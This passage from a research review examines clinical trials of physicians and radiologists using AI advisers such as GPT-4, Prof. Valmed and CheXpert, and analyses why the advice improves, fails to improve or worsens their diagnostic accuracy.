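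A physician's input can also make the model's advice worse. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, ran simulations on 61 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They gave each model the case alone, then with a clinician's reasoning that left out the correct diagnosis. They told the models to do their own analysis. With the clinician's reasoning, GPT-4o, a successor to GPT-4, was 29.8 percentage points less likely to include the correct diagnosis in its list of diagnoses, the largest drop among 21 model configurations. The average drop was 5.4 points, and some newer models that reason at length before answering hardly changed.

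If GPT-4 behaved like its successor, a physician who typed a mistaken hunch may have received a list that supported it. The exchange would then show the physician sticking to a wrong diagnosis, but the model would have given no reason to abandon it. However, the simulated clinicians supplied a full set of diagnoses and next steps, and a short question would probably influence a model less than that.

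### Physicians who pasted in the whole case

If physicians did poorly because they gave GPT-4 too little information, those who gave it the whole case should have scored higher. Siden, Kerman and colleagues (2025) tested this in *A typology of physician input approaches to using AI chatbots*, using saved exchanges from Goh and colleagues' trial and from a second trial on decisions about patients' care. They first interviewed 22 physicians who had tried GPT-4 on three practice cases, and used the interviews to define four approaches to giving the chatbot input.

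| Approach | What the physician enters | A reason physicians gave |
|---|---|---|
| Copy-paster | The entire case | It is the least effort and gives a fuller answer |
| Selective copy-paster | Chosen sections, such as the symptoms | Too much text might overwhelm the chatbot |
| Summarizer | A summary in the physician's own words | It keeps the chatbot off irrelevant details |
| Searcher | A short question, as in a search engine | It gets a brief answer to one specific point |

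Physicians then coded each completed case in the two trials by the largest amount of text the participant entered. The diagnostic trial supplied 95 cases from 22 physicians, and the second trial supplied 158 cases from 42. Technical problems had lost the exchanges of three other physicians in the diagnostic trial. Copy-pasting and searching were the most common approaches. Chen was right that many physicians treated GPT-4 as a search engine, but pasting in the whole case was also common.

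Siden and colleagues had expected physicians who gave GPT-4 fuller input to score higher, but no approach scored higher than the others in either trial. This counts against a simple version of the elicitation explanation. Copy-pasters gave GPT-4 the same facts that the researchers had given it, often along with the case's instructions, such as the request for three possible diagnoses. If that were enough to produce an answer that scored 92%, and physicians adopted what they read, copy-pasters should have scored far higher than searchers.

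The result is too weak to reject the explanation, because physicians chose their own approach. Several said in the interviews that they searched when they already knew how they would answer and needed only a detail. They may have pasted in the whole case when they were stuck. Suppose that without GPT-4 they would have scored 75% on the cases where they searched and 65% on the cases where they pasted. If searching added nothing and pasting added 10 points, they would score 75% on both, and the comparison would not show the benefit of pasting. Siden and colleagues' statistical model adjusts for differences in physicians' ability and cases' difficulty, but not for whether a particular physician was stuck on a particular case. The researchers describe the risk of such confounding as high.

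The researchers also did not check whether GPT-4's answers were right, and could not reliably classify what physicians had asked it to do with the text. Their own prompt may have worked better because of its instructions, not because it contained the full case. So the finding rules out very little about the quality of the advice. It mainly casts doubt on whether pasting in more text would have closed the gap.

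The interviews also suggest that discounting and poor elicitation are partly the same behaviour. One searcher wanted to check whether the evidence supported an idea they already had, and "not have a computer give me a diagnosis initially". That physician discounts the chatbot's diagnosis by not asking for it. The usual experiments on advice cannot capture this because they show the advice to every participant. On some cases in the diagnostic trial, one or two physicians did not consult GPT-4 at all.

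Physicians do change their answers in some settings where the advice is hard to avoid. In *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*, Goh, Bunning and colleagues (2025) had 50 physicians answer four questions about a patient with chest pain, then consider GPT-4's advice. Average accuracy rose from 47% to 65% in one group and from 63% to 80% in the other. For two of the questions, the researchers showed everyone a prepared GPT-4 response. Gains of that size are hard to reconcile with a general refusal to listen to a chatbot, although the study used a single case with multiple-choice questions and included no deliberately wrong advice.

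Kerman, Siden and colleagues (2026), in *I Double Checked It with My Own Knowledge*, interviewed 22 physicians about using GPT-4 on practice cases and summed up their approach as "physician as filter". The physicians checked the chatbot's output against what they already knew and trusted it accordingly. This should catch errors on subjects a physician knows well. It works less well when the physician's knowledge is wrong or incomplete, because a correct but unfamiliar diagnosis can look as doubtful as a wrong one. Those are the cases where switching to the chatbot's diagnosis could help. However, the interviews describe how physicians think they use the chatbot and do not measure how often they reject right or wrong advice.

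### Different behaviour, same average

Goh and colleagues' trial is good evidence that physicians missed a benefit from GPT-4, at least on written cases scored in this way. GPT-4 could score 16 points higher than physicians working without it, but physicians who had access to it gained about 2 points on average, an eighth of the available gain. Very different behaviour could produce that average. For simplicity, suppose that a physician who obtains GPT-4's best answer and adopts it gains all 16 points, and otherwise gains nothing.

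| What happens | Cases where the physician obtains the best answer | Share of those answers adopted | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians discount what they read | 100% | 12.5% | 2 points |
| Physicians rarely obtain it | 12.5% | 100% | 2 points |
| Some of each | 50% | 25% | 2 points |

The trial cannot distinguish between these possibilities because Goh and colleagues did not record what physicians thought before they consulted GPT-4. Researchers could still use the saved exchanges to count how often GPT-4 named the correct diagnosis and how often the physician then gave it as the final answer. This would at least separate advice that physicians ignored from advice they never obtained.

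Even that would not show whether the physicians' resistance was selective, since the researchers planted no wrong advice and GPT-4 probably made few errors on these cases when it had all the facts. Average scores can't show this either. In the earlier 100-case example, an expert who makes 10% of the helpful switches and none of the harmful ones gets about 72 cases right, as does a barely selective expert who makes 20% of the helpful switches and 17% of the harmful ones.

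In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) recorded physicians' first answers to dermatology questions and then showed them a language model's answers, some of which were wrong. Physicians who were wrong at first adopted the model's correct answer in 110 of 171 cases (64.3%), and physicians who were right at first gave up their answer in 17 of the 48 cases where the model was wrong (35.4%).

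## Later physician trials with different tasks, workflows and tools

In a second trial, physicians from the same three academic medical centers did clearly better with GPT-4. This time the questions were mostly about caring for patients rather than diagnosing them. Goh, Gallo, Strong and colleagues (2025), in *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, randomly assigned 92 physicians to work with or without GPT-4 between November 2023 and April 2024. Those with GPT-4 averaged 43.0% and those with only their usual resources averaged 35.7%, an adjusted difference of 6.5 points (95% interval 2.7 to 10.2). GPT-4 alone scored 43.7%.

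### Decisions about tests and treatment

Decisions about care often have no single right answer. The researchers give the example of a two-centimeter lung nodule found by chance. A patient who is unlikely to come back may need a biopsy at once, while repeated scans may be enough for someone with a limited life expectancy. The trial used five cases based on real patients, and for each one a panel of five experts listed the answers that deserved credit. Physicians received each case in stages and could not change earlier answers.

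Graders gave points for reasonable answers, up to a maximum for each question, and took none away for wrong ones. Physicians could therefore add GPT-4's suggestions to their own answers without dropping any, which made its advice easier to use than advice to change a final diagnosis, where accepting the new answer means abandoning the first. Adjusting for answer length reduced the gain from 6.5 points to 3.7 (0.7 to 6.7), but this may remove some of the real benefit, because a useful extra step also makes an answer longer.

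A score that doesn't count errors can't measure how often physicians followed bad advice. As a partial check, a reviewer who did not know which group had written each response rated its potential for harm. The reviewer judged harm highly likely in 4.2% of responses with GPT-4 and 2.9% without it, and moderately likely in 8.5% with it and 11.4% without. GPT-4 does not seem to have greatly increased the number of dangerous decisions, but nobody counted the wrong suggestions physicians saw.

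Physicians with GPT-4 also spent about two minutes longer on each case than those without it, who averaged eleven and a half minutes. The researchers suggest that using GPT-4 may have prompted physicians to stop and think. But the extra time explains little of the gain, which was still 5.4 points after the researchers adjusted for it.

In the management trial, GPT-4 alone scored an estimated 7.3 points higher than physicians without it, and physicians with access to it gained nearly that much. In Goh and colleagues' diagnosis trial, physicians with access gained about an eighth of GPT-4's lead. The comparison is rough, because the 7.3-point estimate comes from 25 answers to five cases and has an interval from −0.7 to 15.4. Physicians' largest estimated gain in the management trial, 12.1 points, was on the questions about diagnosis, though these included tasks such as listing possible causes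 of a lung nodule, where physicians could again add ideas without dropping their own.

### The clinician and the AI each assess the case

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, reused the six cases and 19-point rubric of the diagnosis trial but changed how physicians got the advice. They wrote detailed instructions to make GPT-4 a custom system that worked through a diagnosis with a physician. At the start of each session, a facilitator showed participants how to paste in the whole case, so they didn't have to work out what to ask.

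The 70 physicians used the system in one of two orders. In the AI-second group, they wrote their own answers first, then pasted them into the system with the case. The AI gave its own analysis, followed by a synthesis that marked each diagnosis as coming from the physician, the AI or both, and listed the evidence for and against it. Physicians then kept or revised their answers. In the AI-first group, physicians read the AI's analysis before answering and could ask for the synthesis afterwards.

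| | AI first | AI second |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 27 | 43 |
| Completed cases | 108 | 146 |
| Average score | 85% | 82% |
| Gain over usual resources, in points (95% interval) | 9.9 (4.7 to 15) | 6.8 (4.0 to 9.6) |
| Average time per case | 631 seconds | 688 seconds |

Both gains are measured from a baseline of 75%, the average score for the AI-second group's first answers. The AI alone scored 87% or 90% (the paper gives both figures), so physicians closed between just under half and about four-fifths of the gap between the baseline and the AI's score.

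The two orders differed by 3.0 points overall (−1.7 to 7.6), too small a difference for a trial of this size to detect reliably. The AI-first group did better on the final diagnosis and next steps, by 8.9 points (1.1 to 16). Everett and colleagues suspect that the AI's analysis is more persuasive when physicians read it before completing their own. If so, the AI-first order would help when the AI is right but could do more harm when it is wrong. The AI was rarely far wrong on these cases.

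The AI-second group best shows how physicians changed their minds, because the researchers have both their first and final answers. Physicians started with all 4 points for the final diagnosis and next steps on 61 of the 146 cases, which left 85 with room to improve. Their score rose in 52 of those 85 cases (61%) and fell in 12 cases, all but one by a single point. Everett and colleagues did not sort the cases by whether the AI was right, so these figures are not rates of helpful and harmful switching. But physicians who gave machine advice little weight would not have improved so often. Fourteen of the 43 physicians wrote nothing to the AI beyond the required input, and all 14 still changed their answers.

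Everett and colleagues credit the gains to the collaborative design, since the AI alone did about as well as in the diagnosis trial. That is plausible, but the physicians were different too. Only 8% had never used generative AI, compared with 32% in the earlier trial, and 91% said beforehand that they were open to using AI for complex clinical reasoning. No group used ordinary ChatGPT, so the trial can't separate the effect of the synthesis from that of getting a complete answer. The results fit the elicitation explanation for the earlier trial, because physicians moved toward good advice once the procedure showed it to them.

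The AI-second order has a different weakness, because the AI's answer may shift toward the physician's. Everett and colleagues checked 29 cases from each group. All three of the physician's diagnoses appeared in the AI's supposedly independent list in 48% of AI-second cases and 3% of AI-first cases. For next steps, the figures were 52% and 24%. AI-first physicians had read the AI's list before writing their own, which should have increased the overlap in their group. The physicians' answers therefore most likely influenced the AI's in the AI-second group, even though the AI was instructed to disregard them.

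The sample is small, and the researchers chose this check after the trial, but the effect matches the one that Lopez and colleagues found with simulated clinicians. A system could avoid the problem by producing its analysis before it receives the physician's answers, even if it displays the analysis after the physician has answered.

### A tool no more accurate than the physicians

Physicians can gain little from accepting advice that is no better than what they could find themselves. In the ALLIANCE trial, 82 physicians in Germany and Norway diagnosed three rheumatology cases with or without Prof. Valmed, a language model tool that European regulators have cleared for medical use. According to MedPage Today's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (2026), the physicians' leading diagnosis was correct in 33.3% of cases with the tool and 35.0% without it. Prof. Valmed alone also scored 33.3%.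 Physicians averaged 94 seconds per case with the tool and 206 seconds without it.

The cases were hard. In one, a 61-year-old man had ringing in the ears, worsening hearing loss, joint pain, blurred vision and red eyes, and the correct diagnosis was Cogan syndrome, a rare inflammatory disease. Only about a quarter of the physicians were rheumatologists. The control group could use any resource except language models, according to the registry entry that Syfrah reproduces.

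ALLIANCE and the GPT-4 diagnosis trial both found no significant improvement in physicians' scores, but the AI's lead over physicians working without it was far larger in the GPT-4 trial. The table compares that lead with physicians' gain from having the AI, both in percentage points.

| Trial | AI's lead over physicians without it | Physicians' gain from access |
|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues, diagnosis | 16 | 2 |
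| Management decisions | 7.3 | 6.5 |
| Everett and colleagues, AI second | 12 to 15 | 6.8 |
| Everett and colleagues, AI first | 12 to 15 | 9.9 |
| ALLIANCE | −1.7 | −1.7 |

Resistance might explain the small gain in the GPT-4 diagnosis trial. It is not needed to explain the ALLIANCE result, because physicians in that trial scored about 33%, the same as they would have scored by copying Prof. Valmed's leading diagnosis every time.

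Physicians also gave a diagnosis before using any resources. Yesil Science's *AI did not improve doctors' diagnostic accuracy* (2026) reports these earlier scores as 22.2% in the Prof. Valmed group and 23.3% in the control group, so both groups improved by about 11 points. Without the control group, the Prof. Valmed group's improvement would have looked like an effect of the tool, even though other resources produced a similar improvement. The AI-second gain in Everett and colleagues' trial could also have causes other than the AI, but this is less of a concern because physicians had already used their usual resources before giving their first answers. The trial's AI-first result avoids the problem because it compares different physicians.

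Very different responses to advice can also produce the same before-and-after scores. The percentages imply that the Prof. Valmed group completed 126 cases and went from 28 correct to 42. If the tool was right in a third of cases, regardless of whether the physicians were, they had about 33 chances to switch from a wrong answer to the right one and 19 to switch from the right answer to a wrong one. They would have reached 42 correct by accepting all of the tool's advice uncritically, or by selectively making half of the helpful switches and an eighth of the harmful ones.

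The ALLIANCE researchers lean toward the view that physicians accepted the AI's advice uncritically. MedPage Today quotes them as finding "substantial" over-reliance in exploratory analyses, while under-reliance was uncommon. Average confidence in the Prof. Valmed group rose from 39% to 57% as accuracy rose from 22% to 33%, so physicians became more overconfident even as they improved. But confidence exceeded accuracy in the control group too, so the tool was not the only cause of overconfidence.

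Prof. Valmed may have improved diagnosis, but the trial was too small to confirm it. Physicians listed the correct diagnosis among their top three in 49.2% of cases with the tool and 39.2% without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. The tool also more than halved the time per case with no clear loss of accuracy. That is useful in a busy clinic, but it leaves physicians little time to check what they read.

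The tool also scored modestly on a larger set of cases. Kremer, Langballe and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic performance of Prof. Valmed, ChatGPT-5 Thinking, and OpenEvidence in rheumatology*, gave three AI systems 60 short descriptions of patients, many with rare diseases. Prof. Valmed put the exact diagnosis first in 23.3% of them, ChatGPT-5 Thinking in 26.7% and OpenEvidence, a medical search tool, in 35.0%. The descriptions contained only age, sex, symptoms and medical history, which limited how well any adviser could do. A physician who always accepted Prof. Valmed's first suggestion on such cases would usually be wrong.

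People can sometimes do better with a model than either does alone. *Large Language Models Enhance Diagnostic Reasoning of Medical Students in Rheumatology* (Roemer, Schlicker and colleagues, 2025) reports that students with a language model were more accurate than both students with conventional resources and the model itself. The students with the model took longer, averaging 505 seconds per case compared with 287 for the other students. To beat the model, they must either have filtered its advice or drawn better answers from it than the researchers did. They were not yet experts, though, so they may have been more willing than practising physicians to take its suggestions seriously.

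### Advice that physicians may never have read

*Comparison of Initial Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Final Physician Recommendations* (Zeltzer, Kugler and colleagues, 2025) covers 461 video visits in June and July 2024 at Cedars-Sinai Connect, an online urgent care clinic. Before each visit, an AI system from the company K Health asked the patient about 25 questions, combined the answers with their medical record, and suggested diagnoses, prescriptions, tests and referrals. Physicians had to scroll down to see these suggestions, and nobody recorded whether they did, so they could have departed from the advice without having read it.

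The physicians' decisions matched the AI's recommendations in 57% of visits. Expert reviewers rated the AI's recommendations as optimal in 77.1% of visits and the physicians' decisions in 67.1%. They preferred the AI in 20.8% of visits and the physician in 11.3%, and rated the two equally in the rest.

In visits where the reviewers preferred one side, they chose the AI nearly twice as often as the physicians. If physicians had read all the advice and rejected only the bad parts, the reviewers should have preferred the physicians in most of these visits. But this is weak evidence of indiscriminate discounting, because a physician who never scrolled down would leave the same record as one who read a good recommendation and dismissed it. The final decisions also don't show when the advice helped, because a visit counted as agreement whether the physician changed a wrong decision to match a correct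 recommendation or reached the same decision alone.

Some of the disagreements arose because physicians had information the AI lacked. Patients told physicians things they had not told the AI, such as a recent COVID-19 infection, and physicians could see signs on video that the questionnaire had missed. Physicians also avoided sending some patients to the emergency department unnecessarily. The AI followed guidelines better, for example by ordering a urine culture for a patient with repeated urinary infections when the physician had prescribed treatment without one. It also caught some warning signs that physicians missed, such as eye pain in a contact lens wearer.

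The ratings may favor the AI. The reviewers knew which recommendations were the AI's, and K Health funded the study and had some of its employees take part in the reviewing. The top rating required care that followed guidelines, and K Health had built guideline-based rules into the system. Zeltzer and colleagues also excluded 133 visits in which the system withheld its full advice because it could not determine with confidence whether the patient needed emergency care.

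*Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026) describes a four-week trial in a hospital emergency department that did record whether physicians opened the AI's advice. The trial included 1,138 patients in two parallel units, only one of which had the AI, a system called SHAKED built on several language models. Expert reviewers judged 99 of 100 sampled outputs clinically appropriate, yet use fell from 68% to 30% over the study. Patients stayed an average of 4.9 hours in both units.

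Use also fell within shifts. The odds that a physician would open the system fell by 28% with each additional hour. At that rate, a physician who opened it for half of their patients at the start of a shift would open it for about a fifth after four hours and 7% after eight. Yesil attributes this to fatigue, which is plausible, but the department may also have been busier, or the patients different, later in shifts. Novelty wearing off could explain some of the decline over the four weeks.

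Physicians who don't open the system can't judge its advice, so this decline is not a sign that they found the advice poor. If opening it doesn't depend on whether the advice is right, not looking lowers the helpful and harmful switch rates in the same proportion. For example, physicians who make 60% of the helpful switches and 10% of the harmful ones when they read the advice, but read it for only 30% of patients, will have overall rates of 18% and 3%. From the overall rates alone, they would look much more stubborn than they are. A simpler display might help them, but training them to trust AI would not address their failure to read the advice.

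Physicians were selective about when to use SHAKED, though. The odds that they used it were about three times as high for radiology consultations, which Yesil interprets as saving it for complex decisions. Selective use makes sense if physicians know which cases they need help with, but it works less well for errors they don't suspect, because a physician who feels sure of a wrong diagnosis has little reason to open the system. Hadar (2026), in a Hebrew-language article for the news site ynet, describes an emergency department system called Shaked, apparently the same one, at Rambam hospital in Israel. Its purpose there is to catch what physicians might miss, and the hospital's director calls it a digital safety net.

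## Radiologists underweighting AI on chest X-rays

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports a large experiment in which radiologists saw an AI's predictions on screen next to the X-ray. The AI was more accurate than most of the radiologists, yet showing them its predictions did not make them more accurate on average. They gave the AI too little weight overall, but they also moved toward it in cases where they would have done better to ignore it. Agarwal and colleagues first issued these results in July 2023 and were still revising the paper in August 2026.

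### Readings with and without AI

The experiment involved 227 radiologists and the records of 324 patients from Stanford's health system. Most of the radiologists worked for companies that read scans remotely for American hospitals, and 33 worked for a hospital group in Vietnam. The AI was CheXpert, an image classifier that Stanford researchers trained on about 224,000 chest X-rays and published in 2019. It gave a probability for each abnormality but no explanation. Before starting, the radiologists read about CheXpert's past performance and saw its predictions for 50 example X-rays.

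Agarwal and colleagues randomised whether radiologists saw the AI's predictions, the patient's clinical history, both or neither alongside the X-ray. The history included the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. CheXpert used only the image, so it had none of this information. Radiologists then gave their own probability for each abnormality and, unless they had ruled it out, decided whether to recommend treatment or follow-up. The main results cover two broad categories, airspace opacity (an area of the lung that may contain fluid, pus or blood) and abnormalities of the heart and central chest.

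| Design | Radiologists | What each radiologist read |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 159 | 60 patients once each, 15 with each combination of information |
| 2 | 33 | 60 patients four times each, once with each combination, at least two weeks apart |
| 3 | 35 | 50 patients twice each, first without AI and then with it |

Designs 2 and 3 are the most useful for studying resistance because in both, the same radiologist judges the same patient with and without the AI.

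No definitive test exists for most of these abnormalities, so the researchers asked five experienced chest radiologists at Mount Sinai to assess every patient. An abnormality counted as present if the average of their five probability estimates was above 50%. "Accuracy" in this experiment means agreement with the panel's average judgment.

### A more accurate AI but no average gain

Agarwal and colleagues compared the AI with the radiologists by *AUC*, the chance that a randomly chosen case with an abnormality is rated more likely to have it than a randomly chosen case without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The AI's AUC was 0.85, higher than that of 78% of the radiologists, so most of them would have done better by copying the AI. The best statistical combination of a radiologist's reading and the AI's prediction reached 0.88, only slightly higher than the AI alone.

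The radiologists did respond to the AI. Without it, their probabilities differed from the AI's by an average of 21 percentage points, and seeing its predictions reduced that gap by 18.3%. This is roughly comparable to a weight on advice of 0.2, which is at the low end of the weight people usually give other people's advice.

But the AI did not bring the radiologists' probabilities closer to the specialists' verdicts. The average error was 22.6 points without AI or clinical history, and the AI raised it by an estimated 0.3 points (standard error 0.4). Clinical history reduced the error by 0.9 points. Offering some radiologists a bonus for accuracy made no significant difference.

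The AI's lead depends partly on whose readings are used as the standard. When Agarwal and colleagues replaced the Mount Sinai panel with the average judgment of the other participants, the AI ranked only at the 43rd or 48th percentile, depending on whether those participants had seen the clinical history. This result makes reluctance to follow the AI look more reasonable, although the standard may favor unaided radiologists because it comes from their own readings.

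The result also depends on the measure. Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, analysed 140 of the radiologists across 15 abnormalities. They divided the radiologists into five groups by unaided AUC. With the AI, AUC rose by 0.02 to 0.07 in four of the groups. Radiologists may therefore have become somewhat better at ranking cases even though their probability estimates were no more accurate.

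### Two mistakes in combining evidence

Agarwal and colleagues compare the radiologists with an ideal one who follows Bayes' rule, the rule for revising a probability when new evidence arrives. A radiologist who thinks an abnormality is 20% likely has odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. If the AI's prediction is 12 times as likely when the abnormality is present as when it is absent, the ideal radiologist multiplies the odds by 12, which gives odds of 3, or a probability of 75%.

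Taking logarithms turns this multiplication into addition, and the model then gives each source of evidence a weight:

final log-odds = d × own log-odds + b × AI's evidence

The AI's evidence is the logarithm of the multiplier, and the multiplier in this example is 12. The ideal radiologist has b = d = 1. *Automation neglect* means giving the AI's evidence less weight than one's own, so that b is smaller than d. If b is 0.26 and d is 1, the multiplier shrinks from 12 to 12^0.26, or about 1.9, and the radiologist who started at 20% moves to 32% instead of 75%.

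The ideal radiologist also accounts for the overlap between their own evidence and the AI's, because both look at the same image. Suppose that 15% of patients have an abnormality, and that a single shadow on the X-ray leads both the radiologist and the AI to estimate a 50% probability. If the AI has detected nothing else, its prediction adds no information and the probability should stay at 50%. A radiologist who treats the two judgments as independent counts the shadow twice. Moving from 15% to 50% multiplies the odds by about 5.7, and applying that multiplier again raises 50% to 85%. Agarwal and colleagues call this mistake *signal dependence neglect*.

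The weight estimates come from 11,420 pairs of readings in designs 2 and 3. A version of the model in which radiologists ignore the overlap fitted much better than two versions in which they correct for it. Its estimated weights were 0.26 on the AI's evidence and 0.88 on the radiologist's own. The AI's weight was also lower than the radiologist's in the other two versions.

The size of the automation neglect is less certain than it looks, because these estimates take the radiologists' stated probabilities at face value. In a robustness check, Agarwal and colleagues replaced each stated probability with one that matched how often the abnormality was present. The weights became 0.60 on the AI and 0.64 on the radiologist's own reading. By the paper's definition, that is hardly any automation neglect, although both weights are well below 1. The version that ignores overlap still fitted best,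 so the evidence for that mistake is stronger than the evidence for automation neglect.

The log-odds formula may also misdescribe how people revise their views. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (a data-generating process, here the unknown way an AI arrives at its advice), Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) asked 377 lay participants to judge whether people in photographs were over 21. An AI then told them which answer was more likely. The formula predicts that people who start out nearly certain will change their estimates only slightly, but participants moved most when the AI contradicted a confident first view. The formula captured 42% of the predictable variation in their responses, while two alternative rules each captured more than 90%. Kovach and colleagues found signs of the same pattern in the radiologists' data, so the weight of 0.26 is better read as an average than as a fixed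 discount that radiologists apply to every prediction.

### Harm from uncertain predictions

The average effect was almost zero because gains and losses cancelled out. Radiologists became more accurate when the AI's predicted probability of an abnormality was below 20%. When it was between about 20% and 60%, they became less accurate and made more wrong decisions about follow-up. Few cases had predictions above 80%, so the effect there is unclear.

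Automation neglect alone cannot explain the losses. A radiologist who correctly judges what the AI adds but gives it too little weight adjusts their assessment in the right direction, but not far enough. The ideal radiologist would also change any decision that this radiologist changes. Ignoring the overlap, however, can move the assessment in the wrong direction.

For example, suppose again that 15% of patients have the abnormality. A radiologist notices a faint shadow and puts the probability at 30%, and the AI gives 45%. Suppose also that when a shadow like this one is a real abnormality, the AI usually gives a much higher number, so that 45% is only half as likely with the abnormality as without it. The radiologist should then lower the 30% estimate, even though the AI's prediction looks like strong evidence of the abnormality when compared with the 15% base rate. The table gives the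 final probability for different ways of using the AI's prediction, with a weight of 1 on the radiologist's own reading.

| Use of the AI's prediction | Odds multiplied by | Final probability |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore it | 1 | 30% |
| Correct for overlap, full weight | 0.5 | 18% |
| Correct for overlap, weight of 0.26 | 0.84 | 26% |
| Treat as independent, full weight | 4.6 | 67% |
| Treat as independent, weight of 0.26 | 1.5 | 39% |

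The radiologist in the last row gives the AI only about a quarter of full weight and still does worse than one who ignores it. The low weight limits the harm, but the AI can still change the decision. The median radiologist's recommendations implied that a missed abnormality was about twice as bad as a false alarm, which means recommending follow-up when the probability of an abnormality is above about one third. Without the AI, this radiologist would have stayed at 30% and correctly recommended no follow-up, but the AI raises the estimate to 39%, so the radiologist recommends it.

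Agarwal and colleagues tested this explanation by sorting readings according to what the AI's prediction seemed to indicate on its own and what it added to the radiologist's reading.

| AI's evidence on its own, compared with what it adds | Share of readings | Change in error with AI, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Same direction, equally strong or weaker | 25.1% | −9.5 |
| Same direction, stronger | 52.4% | +3.2 |
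| Opposite direction | 22.5% | +4.2 |

If radiologists ignore overlap, the AI should help in the first group and harm in the third, and it could do either in the second. The results match this prediction. An ideal radiologist would have improved in all three groups.

But some of this pattern may come from chance. Yu and colleagues show that in these data, a radiologist who happens to read a case unusually badly without AI tends to do better on a second reading, and one who reads it unusually well tends to do worse. Because the groups were sorted by the unaided readings, one group could appear to improve and another to get worse even if the AI had no effect. The same problem affects Agarwal and colleagues' finding that AI worsened the readings of radiologists who had been confident that an abnormality was absent. It does not affect the comparison by the AI's confidence, because the AI's prediction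 for each X-ray was fixed.

The AI's overly high probabilities may be a simpler cause of some of the harm. In the largest design, its predictions averaged about 31% and the radiologists' 21%, while by the specialists' standard the two abnormalities were present in about 15% of cases. AUC measures only ranking, so it does not penalise an AI for inflated probabilities. Radiologists who moved their estimates toward the AI's would often have made their own overestimates worse. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the losses from uncertain predictions remained after the researchers recalibrated the radiologists' probabilities.

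### Experience and the size of the AI's errors

Yu and colleagues found no sign that more experienced radiologists gain more from AI, as they should if experts filter advice well because they know their field. Years of experience, specialisation in chest radiology and previous use of AI tools did not predict who benefited, either separately or together. Radiologists who were predicted to gain more, based on a model using all three factors, improved by 0.07 points on a 100-point scale, and the rest improved by 0.09. The radiologists did differ in their response to AI, however, with the half who responded best improving by an average of 0.47 points and the other half getting worse by 0.36.

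Radiologists' unaided skill did not reliably predict how much they benefited from AI either. Weaker radiologists seemed to gain more in a simple comparison, but this was the same chance effect as before, since a bad unaided reading leaves more room for improvement. When Yu and colleagues measured skill on one set of patients and benefit on another, the relationship was no longer significant.

The size of the AI's error mattered much more. Radiologists' error fell by 0.7 points when the AI was within 20 points of the specialists' average probability, and rose by 16.8 points when the AI was off by more than 80. Errors that large were rare, occurring in 371 readings, compared with 176,130 readings in the most accurate group. More accurate predictions were more helpful for eight of the 15 abnormalities, but less helpful for consolidation and bacterial pneumonia.

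AI overestimates caused most of the harm to radiologists' accuracy. Radiologists' error rose by 5.0 points when the AI's probability was 40 to 60 points too high, but fell by 2.1 points when it was too low by the same amount.

| AI's overestimate, in points | Increase in radiologists' error, in points |
|---|---|
| 20 to 40 | 2.9 |
| 40 to 60 | 5.0 |
| 60 to 80 | 7.0 |
| More than 80 | 16.8 |

The increase is roughly a tenth of the AI's overestimate in the first three rows and nearly a fifth in the last. If radiologists could recognise gross overestimates, they should have followed them less closely than mild ones, so the share should have fallen as the overestimates grew. This is a rough test, because the groups contain different cases and the last estimate is imprecise. Yu and colleagues warn that their results do not identify how radiologists think about the AI, but they suggest that radiologists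 "struggle to consistently distinguish" accurate predictions from inaccurate ones.

*Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (Martin, 2026) complicates the finding about skill. Martin included all 227 radiologists and counted yes-or-no answers across the 15 abnormalities. Accuracy was 90.09% without AI and 90.61% with it. Martin also measured the gap between each radiologist's average confidence and their accuracy. Lower unaided accuracy and a smaller confidence gap were each associated with a larger gain from AI when the other was held constant. A difference of one standard deviation in either trait was associated with a difference of about half to two thirds of a percentage point in that gain.

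The link between well-calibrated confidence and better use of advice was not significant under another common measure of calibration, or in a subsample of 140 radiologists that may be the one Yu and colleagues studied. It is still plausible that radiologists who know how often they are wrong would use advice better. Martin used the same experiment as Yu and colleagues, so neither analysis independently replicates the other.

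### Whether the radiologists were selective

The radiologists' response looks closer to indiscriminate than to selective discounting. They adjusted their assessments too little when the AI was confident and usually right, and too much when it was uncertain. Giving every prediction a modest weight would also have helped when the AI was right and hurt when it was wrong. But the radiologists did not ignore the AI, and its wrong predictions made them less accurate, as wrong AI readings have also done to readers of mammograms.

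The radiologists had useful knowledge of their own. At every level of the AI's prediction, they gave a higher probability of an abnormality to patients who had it than to patients who did not. Some resistance to the AI was therefore justified, but they did not apply it to the right cases. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that most cases should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who does not see its prediction, which is one of several proposed rules for when to show AI output.

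A firmer answer would require the helpful and harmful switch rates. Agarwal and colleagues report average errors instead, but researchers could calculate both rates from the public data, which include follow-up decisions by the same radiologists with and without AI. The readings in design 2 were weeks apart, however, so some changed decisions would have had nothing to do with the AI. The averages also don't show the large differences between radiologists, 48% of whom improved with the AI while the rest did not.

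Radiologists may also become less resistant as they get used to a tool. Goldsmith-Pinkham (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists over more than 100,000 scans while a hospital system introduced an AI for detecting pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. They rejected 30% of the AI's positive results at first, but only 12% by the second year. Some rejected half of the positive results, while others accepted nearly all.

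Those figures measure agreement, so the fall could mean that radiologists had learned the AI was reliable or had stopped checking it as carefully. Follow-up scans partly check the cases where the radiologist diagnosed an embolism and the AI did not. In 54% of the follow-up scans within 30 days, the radiologist and the AI agreed there was no embolism. The AI may have been right the first time in many of these cases, but treatment could also have cleared some of the clots.

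## Radiologists following wrong AI readings of mammograms

Radiologists gave too little weight to an AI's readings of chest X-rays, but wrong AI advice can still change many of their answers. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues gave 27 radiologists mammograms to categorise, along with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the least experienced radiologists chose the correct category 19.8% of the time and the most experienced 45.5%.

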